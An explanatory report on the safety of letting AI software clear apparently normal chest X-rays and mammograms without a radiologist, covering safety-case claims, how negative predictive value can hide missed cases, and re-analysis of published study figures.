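# Safety cases for letting AI act alone only on the easy cases

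## What does it mean to let AI act alone only on the easy cases?

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical images such as chest X-rays and breast X-rays (mammograms). With most of this software, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, still looks at every image. A newer kind closes some cases without a doctor. It follows a normal-only boundary, a rule that lets the AI close a case alone if it classifies the case as clearly normal and requires it to send all others to a person. A case the AI closes is a cleared case, and one it sends to a person is a referred case. A missed case is a cleared case that had the disease or finding being looked for.

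Two products hold European certificates to work this way. Oxipit's ChestLink received its certificate for chest X-rays in 2022, according to the company's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. Vara, from a Berlin company of the same name, received one for screening mammograms in September 2026, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). Developers have built or proposed similar arrangements for cervical slides, eye photographs, skin lesions and prescription renewals.

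The argument for the boundary is that most images show nothing wrong, AI can reliably recognise many of those, and a person takes over whenever there is doubt. This works only if the cases AI clears really are harmless, but nobody reviews those cases afterwards unless someone arranges a check.

### One chest X-ray

Suppose a family doctor sends a woman for a chest X-ray because of a cough. The AI turns the image into a number. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) studied one way to do this, using 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Commercial software gave each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, including lung nodules, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. Schalekamp and colleagues used the highest of the ten scores to measure how abnormal the X-ray was. The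 AI clears an X-ray when that highest score is below a chosen threshold.

If the woman's highest score is 4, for a possible nodule, and the threshold is 10, the AI clears her film. If it had scored 12 for fluid around the lung, the film would have gone to a radiologist, however low the other nine scores were.

What happens next depends on the product. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink writes and signs the normal reports itself, and every other film goes onto the radiologists' worklist in order of priority, with the suspected findings marked. (Sectra, an imaging company, now owns ChestLink, as AuntMinnie reported in *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.) AuntMinnie gives the software's two possible verdicts as "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal". The second is not a diagnosis, and in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*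 Oxipit says it expects radiologists to find most of the referred patients healthy. So the only conclusion the AI can deliver unsupervised is that nothing is wrong.

The AI may refer the woman's X-ray to a radiologist, who reads it much as before. If the AI clears it, her doctor gets a report saying the X-ray is normal, and no radiologist looks at it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow for the United Kingdom that would let her doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion, but that helps only if the doctor has some reason to distrust the report.

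People choose the threshold, and the choice matters a great deal. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) simulated different thresholds on 114,229 past mammograms, using a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. A low threshold would have cleared 36% of the mammograms, including 49 with cancer. A higher one would have cleared 75%, including 223 with cancer, some of which a radiologist would also have missed.

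### How this differs from other AI in the reading room

Vara rightly complains that people in the field use the word "autonomous" loosely. The oldest tools, on sale since the early 2000s, mark regions of a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect. The next generation, which arrived about ten years ago, also rates how suspicious each region is. With both generations, the radiologist reads the whole image and can overrule the software in either direction.

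Other software sorts the queue so that the radiologist sees the worrying films sooner. RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software* explains that in the United States, makers of these "triage" devices must state that the devices only flag and prioritise patients and do not diagnose. If the software underrates a film, the patient waits longer, but a radiologist still reads it. Vara confusingly calls its clearing mode "autonomous triage", although a film underrated in that mode never reaches a radiologist.

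AI can also replace one of two human readers. Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Vara (2025) announced a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader, so one human still reads every woman's mammogram. Under the 2026 certificate, no human reads the mammograms that the software clears.

Some software does part of the work without acting alone. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product listing, describes software that picks out mammograms it rates normal with very high confidence and fills in the report for a radiologist. Oxipit starts each hospital with an audit of old images, then has people check the AI's reports, and only then lets the software report alone. The algorithm can be identical in the last two stages, with the only change being whether a person checks its reports, so "autonomous" describes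 the workflow more than the software.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, call this arrangement "believe the negative", meaning that a patient counts as negative if either the AI or the radiologist calls the case negative. Together they can therefore find disease only in the cases the AI refers, however good the radiologist is. Besides saving labour, the arrangement can clear healthy people whom a radiologist would have called back for needless tests.

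### Why the normal cases

There are many easy cases, especially in screening. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and Bernstein and colleagues put the share without cancer at over 99%. (The gap probably consists largely of women whom radiologists recall for further tests and who turn out to be healthy.) For chest X-rays, the share of normal films depends on the patients. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, cite rates of abnormal findings between 1% and 20%, and Oxipit says that up to 80% of films in primary care may show no abnormality. But in the two Dutch hospitals, only 29% of the films were strictly normal. The argument that AI could take on many cases is therefore much stronger for screening healthy people than for a hospital ward.

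Radiologists are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, against an EU average of 12.7, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. AI that only assists radiologists has not relieved the pressure. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI in some form, but of those that use it to support image interpretation, nearly three-quarters report no effect on workload, as you would expect if somebody still has to read every image.

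Oxipit gives another reason for letting its software act alone only on normal films. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, which the software does not see. Limiting the software to films that any radiologist would call normal avoids the disagreement, but the software still lacks the history.

Schalekamp and colleagues point out that normal chest X-rays are the quickest to read, so clearing 15% of the films saves less than 15% of the reading time.

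### Counting with 10,000 cases

Five measures describe how well a boundary works, and all of them can be calculated from one table. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 people who have a chest X-ray, 500 of whom have the disease in question.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI clears the case | 10 | 5,700 | 5,710 |
| AI refers the case | 490 | 3,800 | 4,290 |
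| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease (500 of 10,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI does not clear (490 of 500, or 98%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the AI clears (5,700 of 9,500, or 60%).

The other two measures are shares of the cleared cases. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share that are truly normal, here 5,700 of 5,710, or 99.8%. The false omission rate is the share that are not, here 10 of 5,710, or just under 0.2%. The same ten missed people are 2% of the sick and 0.2% of the cleared, so a percentage of missed cases is ambiguous unless it is clear which group it refers to.

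A hospital running the software sees only the row totals. It knows that the AI cleared 5,710 people, but it can't tell that they split into 5,700 and 10 unless someone finds out what those people really had.

Some researchers use "sensitivity" and "specificity" the other way round. Schalekamp and colleagues treat a normal film as the thing to detect, so their 53% "sensitivity" for normal films is what this report calls specificity. The AI cleared 254 of the 479 normal films. Across all 1,670 films, it cleared 314, or 19%. Vasilev and colleagues' review mistakenly lists 53% as the share of all films cleared, which makes the software appear to clear nearly three times as many films as it did.

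### What "easy" means

Oxipit says that ChestLink handles films that look normal to any radiologist, that it does so when it is highly confident, and that the patient must then be healthy "without any doubt". Oxipit is treating three ideas as one: the film is easy for people, the AI scores it confidently, and the patient is at low risk. All three are often true of the same film, but they don't have to be.

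People and AI do not find the same images easy. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 26 breast cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The AI had scored 15 of them below its maker's cut-off, though at least one radiologist had found each suspicious. These had a median size of 9 mm. The AI had flagged the other 11, which had a median size of 21 mm and had each been passed by at least one radiologist. Because the 26 cases were picked for being contentious, they cannot show how often this happens, but they make it hard to assume that whatever the AI passes would have been obvious to a person.

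A Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, includes 24 cancers found at screening that the AI had given a low score, between 1 and 7 out of 10. On a second look, radiologists considered five of them visible enough to count as errors by the AI. If a programme had let the AI clear every mammogram scoring 7 or lower on its own, nobody would have read those 24 mammograms.

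Some images look easy to everyone but belong to someone with cancer. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The AI had given 19 of them a low score. Three radiologists, who by then knew where each tumour had appeared, reviewed the images and found nothing in 12 of the 19 that would have justified a recall. Removing the radiologist would probably have made no difference to those 12 women, since a radiologist would not have recalled them either. But they were not at low risk, and neither the AI's confidence nor a human reading could have shown that. Such cancers are rare (about 0.15% of the women screened had an interval cancer), so a low score can still mean a low chance of cancer.

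A chest X-ray often doesn't show what puts a patient at risk. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray examination, even if the chest X-ray is normal. An AI that sees only the chest X-ray can correctly call it normal and still falsely reassure the doctor.

### What "normal" means

Nash and colleagues report that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. What is normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a young one, and some odd-looking findings are expected after an operation. They add that some consider calling a film normal harder than spotting disease, which casts doubt on the idea that normal films are the easy ones.

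The definition of an easy case can change a safety figure more than a better algorithm would. Schalekamp and colleagues had three radiologists sort every film into five grades: normal, clinically irrelevant findings (such as a pacemaker or other device), clinically relevant findings (such as an enlarged heart), urgent findings (such as a mass) and critical findings (such as a collapsed lung). At a cautious threshold, the AI cleared 314 films, of which 254 were strictly normal, 45 had irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant ones, 4 had urgent ones and none had critical ones.

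The NPV for the 314 films the AI cleared depends on which findings make a film abnormal. It is 81% (254 of 314) if any finding counts, 94% if irrelevant findings are excluded, and 98% if only urgent and critical findings count.

The software and the clinic can also define "normal" differently. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, found that their AI flagged 112 of 458 normal films as abnormal. Some of these showed nipple shadows, which the AI misread as something in the lung. The researchers suspect that others showed real but harmless findings, such as old rib fractures, and that radiologists had called these films normal because no follow-up was needed. A stricter definition in the software wastes radiologists' time, while a looser one lets the software clear films with findings that the doctor wanted to know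 about.

In mammography, the question is narrower, whether the woman has breast cancer, but the answer depends on how long she is followed. Bernstein and colleagues counted a mammogram as negative if no cancer was diagnosed during at least 12 months of follow-up. Moshina and colleagues counted interval cancers for up to 24 months. If a woman's cancer was found 18 months after a clear mammogram, the first study could count the mammogram as correctly "normal" and the second could count the cancer as an interval cancer.

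## What would a safety case for this boundary have to show?

Before a hospital lets software close cases alone, somebody ought to explain why that is safe. In the nuclear and defence industries, this explanation is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry took it up in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal and leaves operators to show how they will meet it, on the theory that they know their own machinery best.

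Safety cases have critics. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review pointed out that a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues recommend safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful.

Developers of the most advanced AI have recently taken up safety cases too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Those safety cases mostly concern what a general-purpose model could do, whoever uses it. A normal-only boundary is an easier subject because it involves one task, one kind of image and a known hospital.

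### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that patients whose X-rays score below 10 very rarely have an urgent finding. The evidence is a table of results from 5,000 of the hospital's old films, which three radiologists have reread. The argument is that next year's patients will resemble the patients in those films, and that the radiologists' consensus is close enough to the truth. Most of the doubt is about the argument, since nobody is likely to dispute the table.

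A safety case should also state its assumptions. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if body heat shows through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. The safety case for a chest X-ray tool might assume that every patient is an adult who can stand, and then someone has to keep other patients' X-rays away from the tool.

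In England, the National Health Service (NHS) already requires a version of this for health IT systems. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer keeps a log of hazards, appoints a clinical safety officer and writes a clinical safety case report, which it must share with the hospital. Under DCB0160, the hospital must assess the risks of using the product on its own site, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed it. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the standards do not cover medical software that is separate from any health IT system. A tool that files signed reports in a hospital's radiology system would presumably fall under them, although UK rules still require a human to sign every report.

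Many hospitals do not do this paperwork. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the digital tools they got answers about, 70% had neither report and 17% had both. The study covered digital tools of every kind, and presumably few were AI that reads X-rays. Even a complete set of reports might not show that an AI tool is safe, because NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not deal adequately with AI. The focus groups it consulted wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes live. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quotes the AI researcher Rajpurkar suggesting independent certification bodies. With these, someone other than the seller and the buyer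 would at least have checked the safety case.

### Six claims

For a normal-only boundary, the top claim might be that this hospital can let this software close chest X-rays from family doctors' patients, at this threshold, without unacceptable harm. That depends on six smaller claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The case is of a kind the system was tested on.
2. A low score means low risk here.
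3. The remaining missed cases are few and mild enough.
4. Radiologists handle referred cases at least as well as before.
5. Someone will notice failures.
6. The hospital can withdraw the boundary in time.

**The kind of case.** The hospital needs a written description of the patients and X-ray machines in the tests, with separate results for each large group of patients. It also needs a check that sends any other kind of case to a radiologist, whatever its score. Habli and colleagues describe a check that measures how common an image's features are, because software is more likely to misclassify unusual images. They also report an experiment in which image classifiers got worse at different rates as researchers added more haze to ordinary photographs, and the one that did best on clear photographs did not stay the best. So a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images could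 defeat this claim, as could a child's X-ray that the check misses. The software can also work badly for one group of patients even if its average results are good. Nash and colleagues mention studies that found lower sensitivity in patients from ethnic minorities.

**What a low score means.** A film can be of a familiar kind and still get a misleading score. The claim includes the word "here" because the share of cleared films that are wrong depends on how common disease is among the patients. The best evidence would come from running the software on the hospital's own films and comparing its scores with a reference standard, the method used to decide what each case truly was. The sample must include enough sick patients to measure how many score below the threshold. The claim fails if a cluster of them does, or if the disease that worries the doctor often doesn't show on an X-ray.

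**The AI's errors must be few and mild enough to accept.** *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital's first day of using an AI that grades knee arthritis. The team had spent almost a year planning and had tested the software against local experts, but it got the first patient wrong. One error proves little, because the software had been wrong in 13% of test cases, but it made the team realise that they did not know what error rate they would accept.

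The evidence for this claim is a count of missed cases, sorted by severity, from a sample large enough to include rare disasters. Schalekamp and colleagues found no critical findings among the 314 films their AI cleared. If the true rate of critical findings were 1 in 105, a sample that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. A hospital that clears 30,000 films a year could not rule out nearly 300 critical misses a year from that result alone. Severity also depends on how soon there will be another chance to find the problem. A patient with a collapsed lung may not live to have a second X-ray, while one with a slow-growing nodule often will.

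In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, AI set cautiously enough to catch over 99% of abnormal films still sent between a third and nearly three-quarters of healthy patients to a radiologist. Radiologists would see fewer plainly normal films and a higher proportion of difficult ones. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists would tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that the AI's false alarms could lead to needless tests. They suggest more breaks, or mixing some normal films back in.

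To support the claim, a hospital could compare how much disease radiologists find in this group of patients, and how many of the patients they send for further tests, before and after the change. It would also have to show that radiologists spend the saved time on referred cases. If managers cut staff because the workload is lighter, there is little reason to expect those patients to do any better.

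**Noticing failures.** Hospitals normally learn about reading errors when two radiologists' reports disagree, but no radiologist reports on a cleared case. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of cleared films. They do not expect error reports from staff to fill the gap, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. Habli and colleagues explain that in aviation a monitor can switch from an AI component to a simpler backup when performance drops, but this is hard with software that classifies images, because the right answer isn't available for comparison at the time.

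Software errors can last for years. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a case in which clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients because of a coding mistake in QRISK2, a calculator that British doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. A monitoring plan supports this claim if it states how many films radiologists will re-read and how quickly they would probably detect a given rise in misses, but defeats it if it relies on complaints to reveal errors.

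**Withdrawing in time.** Switching the software off is easy, but someone then has to read the films. If a hospital clears 300 films a day and discovers a fault after 60 days, it has 18,000 old films to re-read. At an extra 100 a day, its radiologists would need six months, not counting the 300 new films that arrive every day. A convincing plan would name the person who can stop the software and the result that would trigger a stop, and show where the extra readers would come from. It would also require the hospital to keep a list of every cleared patient.

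That last part may get harder with time. A hospital can lose its reserve of radiologists without sacking anyone if it doesn't replace those who leave. Healthcare in Europe reports that turnover among American radiologists rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of European radiologists will retire within five years. Lee and colleagues also point out that software updates to an AI system can invalidate earlier evidence about it, so the hospital needs to know about every update and decide whether to suspend clearing until it has new results.

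### Safe enough compared with what?

Someone has to choose a standard for how many misses are few enough. A hospital could require the AI to miss no more disease than one radiologist would, or it could compare the whole new pathway, including both AI and radiologists, with the whole current one. It could also allow no extra critical misses or set a fixed limit on the miss rate.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the safety case succeeds. In an invented breast screening programme of 100,000 women, 800 have cancer. One radiologist alone would overlook 200 of the cancers. Two radiologists currently read every mammogram, and together they overlook 140.

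The programme then lets AI clear 60,000 of the mammograms, including 50 with cancer. The two radiologists would have overlooked 40 of those 50. They read the other 40,000 mammograms as well as before and overlook 100 cancers there, so the programme now overlooks 150 cancers instead of 140. Suppose the ten extra cancers are all small and slow-growing, and the programme counts only fast-growing ones as critical.

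| Standard | Result in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than one reader | AI clears 50 cancers; one radiologist would overlook 200 | Pass |
| No worse than the present pathway | 150 cancers overlooked, against 140 now | Fail |
| No extra critical misses | No extra fast-growing cancers overlooked | Pass |
| AI clears at most 5% of cancers | AI clears 50 of 800, or 6.25% | Fail |

The one-reader standard makes the AI look better than it is. The AI cleared only 50 cancers because it could pass 40,000 women to somebody else, and no radiologist could recall that many for further tests. Almost any decent system will meet this standard if its threshold is low enough. Nash and colleagues' proposal that AI should do at least as well as the Royal College of Radiologists expects of people who report chest X-rays has the same weakness. One person usually reads each chest X-ray, so the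 reader and the pathway are nearly the same. But the radiologist will still overlook some disease in the films the AI refers, and those misses need to be added to the AI's.

Comparing whole pathways is more informative, because it includes everybody. It also includes improvements elsewhere. If the radiologists in the example used their spare time to find ten more cancers among the referred women, the programme would find as many cancers as before. But the comparison requires knowing how much the present pathway misses, and Lee and colleagues note that the human systems used as a baseline often never had to pass a formal test. The comparison is also easier to pass where the present service is bad.

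A fixed limit on the error rate is no looser where the existing service is poor, but it is hard to say what the limit should be. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest level in ordinary machine-safety standards allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, while AI classifiers at the time typically got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. A normal-only boundary can do better than that on the cases it clears, because it can refer the difficult ones. A safety case can also mix standards. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for spotting wildfires that must detect 95% of the fires it images, but can raise false alarms as often as the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A hospital could similarly set a fixed limit for critical misses and use the pathway comparison for the rest, which seems better than relying on any one of the four standards.

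Many people want AI to do better than humans. When Lenskjold and colleagues polled 44 members of their radiology department, the average acceptable error rate was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents thought that AI used for screening should outperform the average specialist. A system that only matched the present pathway would disappoint them, even if it freed radiologists for other work. Lenskjold and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether slightly lower accuracy might be acceptable in exchange for a smaller workload.

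### The harm of delay

A fair safety case would compare the boundary with radiologists as they work now, who make mistakes and have backlogs. Lenskjold and colleagues cite error rates of 3% to 6% for general X-rays. Delays matter too, because an unread X-ray that shows cancer helps the patient no more than a misread one. Nash and colleagues give an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

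Clearing a modest share of films with AI can make a growing backlog shrink. Suppose a department receives 1,000 films a day and can read 950, so its backlog grows by 50 a day. If AI clears 200 of the new films each day, the backlog shrinks by 150 a day, and a backlog of 15,000 disappears in 100 days. But normal films are quick to read. If those 200 would have taken only as long as 100 average ones, clearing the backlog would take 300 days.

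Using AI only to sort the queue, with radiologists still reading every film, would help the sickest patients and is safer if the department can keep up. But sorting does not create reading time. In a department that falls 50 films further behind every day, the films that look most normal would move to the bottom of the queue and wait longer and longer. The realistic alternative to letting AI clear a film may then be that nobody reads it for months. This is the best argument for the boundary, and it applies only where the shortage is real and other ways of adding readers have failed.

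Having a radiologist read every film alongside AI may also achieve less than it seems to. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a proposal by Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Topol to give AI and radiologists separate jobs, with AI handling some cases alone in one version. They want to keep radiologists from trusting the software too much or ignoring it when it is right.

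### Losing the only check

Still, a second look by a radiologist can catch many of the cases AI misses. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared several AI services with radiologists who could see the AI's results, using CT scans of patients with suspected bleeding inside the skull. The AI services missed 45 bleeds, or 4.1%, and the radiologists missed 12, or 1.1%. The services were not set up to clear only the safest cases, so a cautious threshold would probably have narrowed the gap.

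One explanation, from *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), is that people tend to make errors of perception or fatigue, while AI tends to fail on unfamiliar images or for lack of context. Their mistakes therefore only partly overlap, and each can catch some of the other's. Under a normal-only boundary, a radiologist can still correct the AI's false alarms but never sees the cases it misses, so only half of this protection remains.

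Being cleared wrongly can also be worse than waiting. A patient with a normal report may stop looking for the cause of a cough, while a patient in a queue knows that the answer hasn't come, and a worried doctor can ask for it. Software can make the same mistake with every similar patient, whereas a tired radiologist's lapses are scattered. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, said that one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a systematic error could be catastrophic.

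Re-reading a sample of cleared cases restores only a little of the lost protection. If radiologists in the invented screening programme re-read 5% of the 60,000 cleared mammograms, those 3,000 images would include two or three of the 50 cancers on average. The radiologists would overlook four out of five of those cancers, so they would find about one cancer for every 6,000 mammograms they re-read.

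## Why can a very high negative predictive value hide many missed cases?

Studies of a normal-only boundary often lead with its NPV, the share of cleared cases that are truly normal. *Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024), a summary by the software company Qure.ai, gives an NPV of 99.92% for the company's own product. But a high NPV doesn't show that software misses few sick people. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that clears everybody has an NPV of 99%, even though it misses every sick person.

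### Where the number comes from

Write p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The AI clears a share 1 − Se of the sick, so missed cases make up (1 − Se) × p of everyone tested. It clears a share Sp of the healthy, so rightly cleared people make up Sp × (1 − p). Dividing the missed cases by all the cleared ones gives:

false omission rate = (1 − Se) × p / [(1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p)]

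Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 64%, and three clinics with very different patients each use it on 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Sick people | Sick people cleared (missed) | Healthy people cleared | Missed per 10,000 cleared | NPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8% | 80 | 3.2 | 6,349 | 5 | 99.95% |
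| 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 5,760 | 69 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 200 | 3,200 | 588 | 94.1% |

The tool misses 4% of the sick in every row. Between the top row and the bottom one, the number of missed people rises about sixtyfold, because more people are sick. Meanwhile the number of healthy people who dilute them falls by half. The false omission rate therefore rises nearly 120-fold, although the tool has not changed. (The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, and often they don't.)

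A developer can therefore get a high NPV by choosing patients who rarely have the disease. This tool reaches an NPV of 99.9% wherever fewer than about 1.6% of patients have the disease. If half the patients had it, the tool would need a sensitivity of 99.94% to reach the same NPV with the same specificity.

A clinic can raise its NPV without finding any more sick people. Suppose the clinic in the middle row also starts to X-ray 10,000 healthy job applicants, and the tool clears 6,400 of them. The same 40 sick people still go home with a normal report, but they now make up 33 of every 10,000 cleared cases instead of 69.

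### Three large studies with almost the same NPV

The January 2026 review by Vasilev and colleagues lists counts from eleven studies of chest X-ray sorting, with about 2.9 million films in total. Three studies supply 98% of the films. They covered visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), hospitals and diagnostic centres in India, and Moscow's screening programme. The table below shows rates recalculated from the review's counts for these three studies and for two much smaller hospital studies, from Denmark and London.

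| Study | Films with disease or findings | Share of those films cleared | Missed per 10,000 cleared | NPV | NPV of clearing everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UAE | 1.5% | 3.8% | 8 | 99.92% | 98.5% |
| India | 0.3% | 33.3% | 10 | 99.90% | 99.7% |
| Moscow | 45.2% | 0.1% | 9 | 99.91% | 54.8% |
| Denmark | 71.9% | 0.9% | 769 | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| London | 82.7% | 5.5% | 2,697 | 73.0% | 17.3% |

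The three large studies had very similar NPVs, but on these counts the AI cleared one in 900 abnormal films in Moscow, one in 26 in the UAE and one in three in India. The software in the Indian study would have missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films, and its NPV would have been only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of a program that clears everyone.

In the UAE study, Qure.ai's qXR software processed more than 1.3 million films from 33 centres between January 2021 and June 2022. By the review's counts, it would have cleared 936,252 of them, including 749 of the 19,632 that were abnormal. It would therefore have missed about 500 people a year despite an NPV of 99.92%. The study measured agreement with radiologists, so the 749 excludes any disease that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

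The other two large studies need more care because only the Danish and London papers included complete counts. Vasilev and colleagues calculated the remaining counts from whatever percentages the other papers gave.

### The Indian counts are probably a mistake

In *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues (2025) report a precision of 99.8%, a recall of 99.6% and an NPV of 99.9% for sorting normal films from abnormal ones. Precision is the share of flagged films that are truly abnormal. Recall is another name for sensitivity, so by their account the software missed 0.4% of abnormal films.

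The review's version seems to come from a misread percentage. The paper reports a precision of 99.8%, and the reviewers apparently also used that figure as the share of films the software cleared. Clearing 99.8% of the 1,012,851 films would mean clearing 1,010,825. With an NPV of 99.9%, 1,011 of those would be missed cases, and a precision of 99.8% would split the remaining 2,026 films into 2,022 abnormal and 4 normal. These are exactly the four counts in the review.

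The paper's three percentages are consistent only if about a fifth of the films were abnormal (10% to 30%, allowing for rounding), but the review's counts imply 0.3%. The "missed third" therefore illustrates well how many missed cases an NPV of 99.9% can hide, but it is poor evidence about this particular software.

The paper's figures are also unreliable. It lists recall and sensitivity in separate columns with different values, although they are the same measure. For patients over 75, for example, recall is 95.0% and sensitivity is 96.3%. No age group has a sensitivity above 98%, so the reported 99.6% for all patients can't be right unless the age table is about a different task. The paper also reports a recall of 100.35% for tuberculosis after deployment, which is impossible.

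The estimated number of missed cases depends on which figures are right. If sensitivity were 97%, specificity 98% and a fifth of the films abnormal, 76 of every 10,000 cleared films would be missed cases, whereas an NPV of 99.9% implies 10. The software also did not clear anyone alone in this study, since radiologists reviewed its findings after deployment.

### Moscow's missing false alarms

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) ran three AI products on 575,549 screening films, and the products classified 54.8% of the films as normal. Vasilev is the first author of both this study and the review, which treats the Moscow result as the practical benchmark for everyone else.

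The review's counts for Moscow contain no false positives. They treat all 260,058 referred films as abnormal, which would mean that 45% of people at a routine screening had an abnormal chest X-ray, far above the review's own usual range of 1% to 20%. The counts also imply a specificity of 100%, but Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) explain in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* that the team set the products for maximum sensitivity and regarded specificity as unimportant. An earlier test that the review cites found a specificity of about 77% at a sensitivity of 100%, so a fair number of the people referred must have been healthy.

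The study's definition of "not normal" may account for some of the 45%, since it included age-related changes, congenital features and signs of past surgery. Other data from the same city suggest that much less than 45% was disease. *Frequency of Abnormal Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues, 2024) searched 562,077 Moscow reports from 2021 for twelve kinds of finding, and 16.7% mentioned at least one. In most of those, the only finding was an enlarged heart, which the sorting study classes as clinically insignificant, along with calcifications and healed fractures. Excluding the reports that mention only one of these three findings leaves about 5% of all reports. *Comparison of the methods of operation of the artificial intelligence system* (Nikitin, Plaksin and colleagues, 2024) similarly puts the share of screening films without disease at up to 95%.

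This changes the miss rate considerably. The sorting study found 411 missed cases, and the review counts only the 290 that were clinically significant. It then divides those 290 by all the films with any deviation whatsoever, and so arrives at 0.1%. If about 5% of the films had a clinically significant finding, the proper denominator is closer to 29,000, and the software missed about 1% of them. That is still a good result, but it is roughly ten times worse. (The 2021 reports include X-rays of people with symptoms, so among people who came only for screening the share could be lower than 5%, and the miss rate higher.)

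The NPV is 99.91% either way, because it depends only on the cleared films. Nobody could have spotted the problem from it.

The Moscow papers also divide their errors by all the films, which makes the rates look smaller. Bazhin and colleagues give an error rate of 0.071%, or 411 errors in 575,549 films. Those 411 errors are 0.13% of the 315,491 cleared films. The headline figure of 99.95% "fully correct" sorting is also a share of all the films, with every needless referral counted as correct.

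### When most of the films are abnormal

The Danish study found the opposite combination, a high sensitivity with a lower negative predictive value. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on 1,529 hospital patients, 72% of whom had abnormal films. The tool cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%. But it cleared only 130 films in total, so one in thirteen cleared films was abnormal. That is nearly a hundred times the UAE rate, even though this tool cleared a smaller share of the abnormal films.

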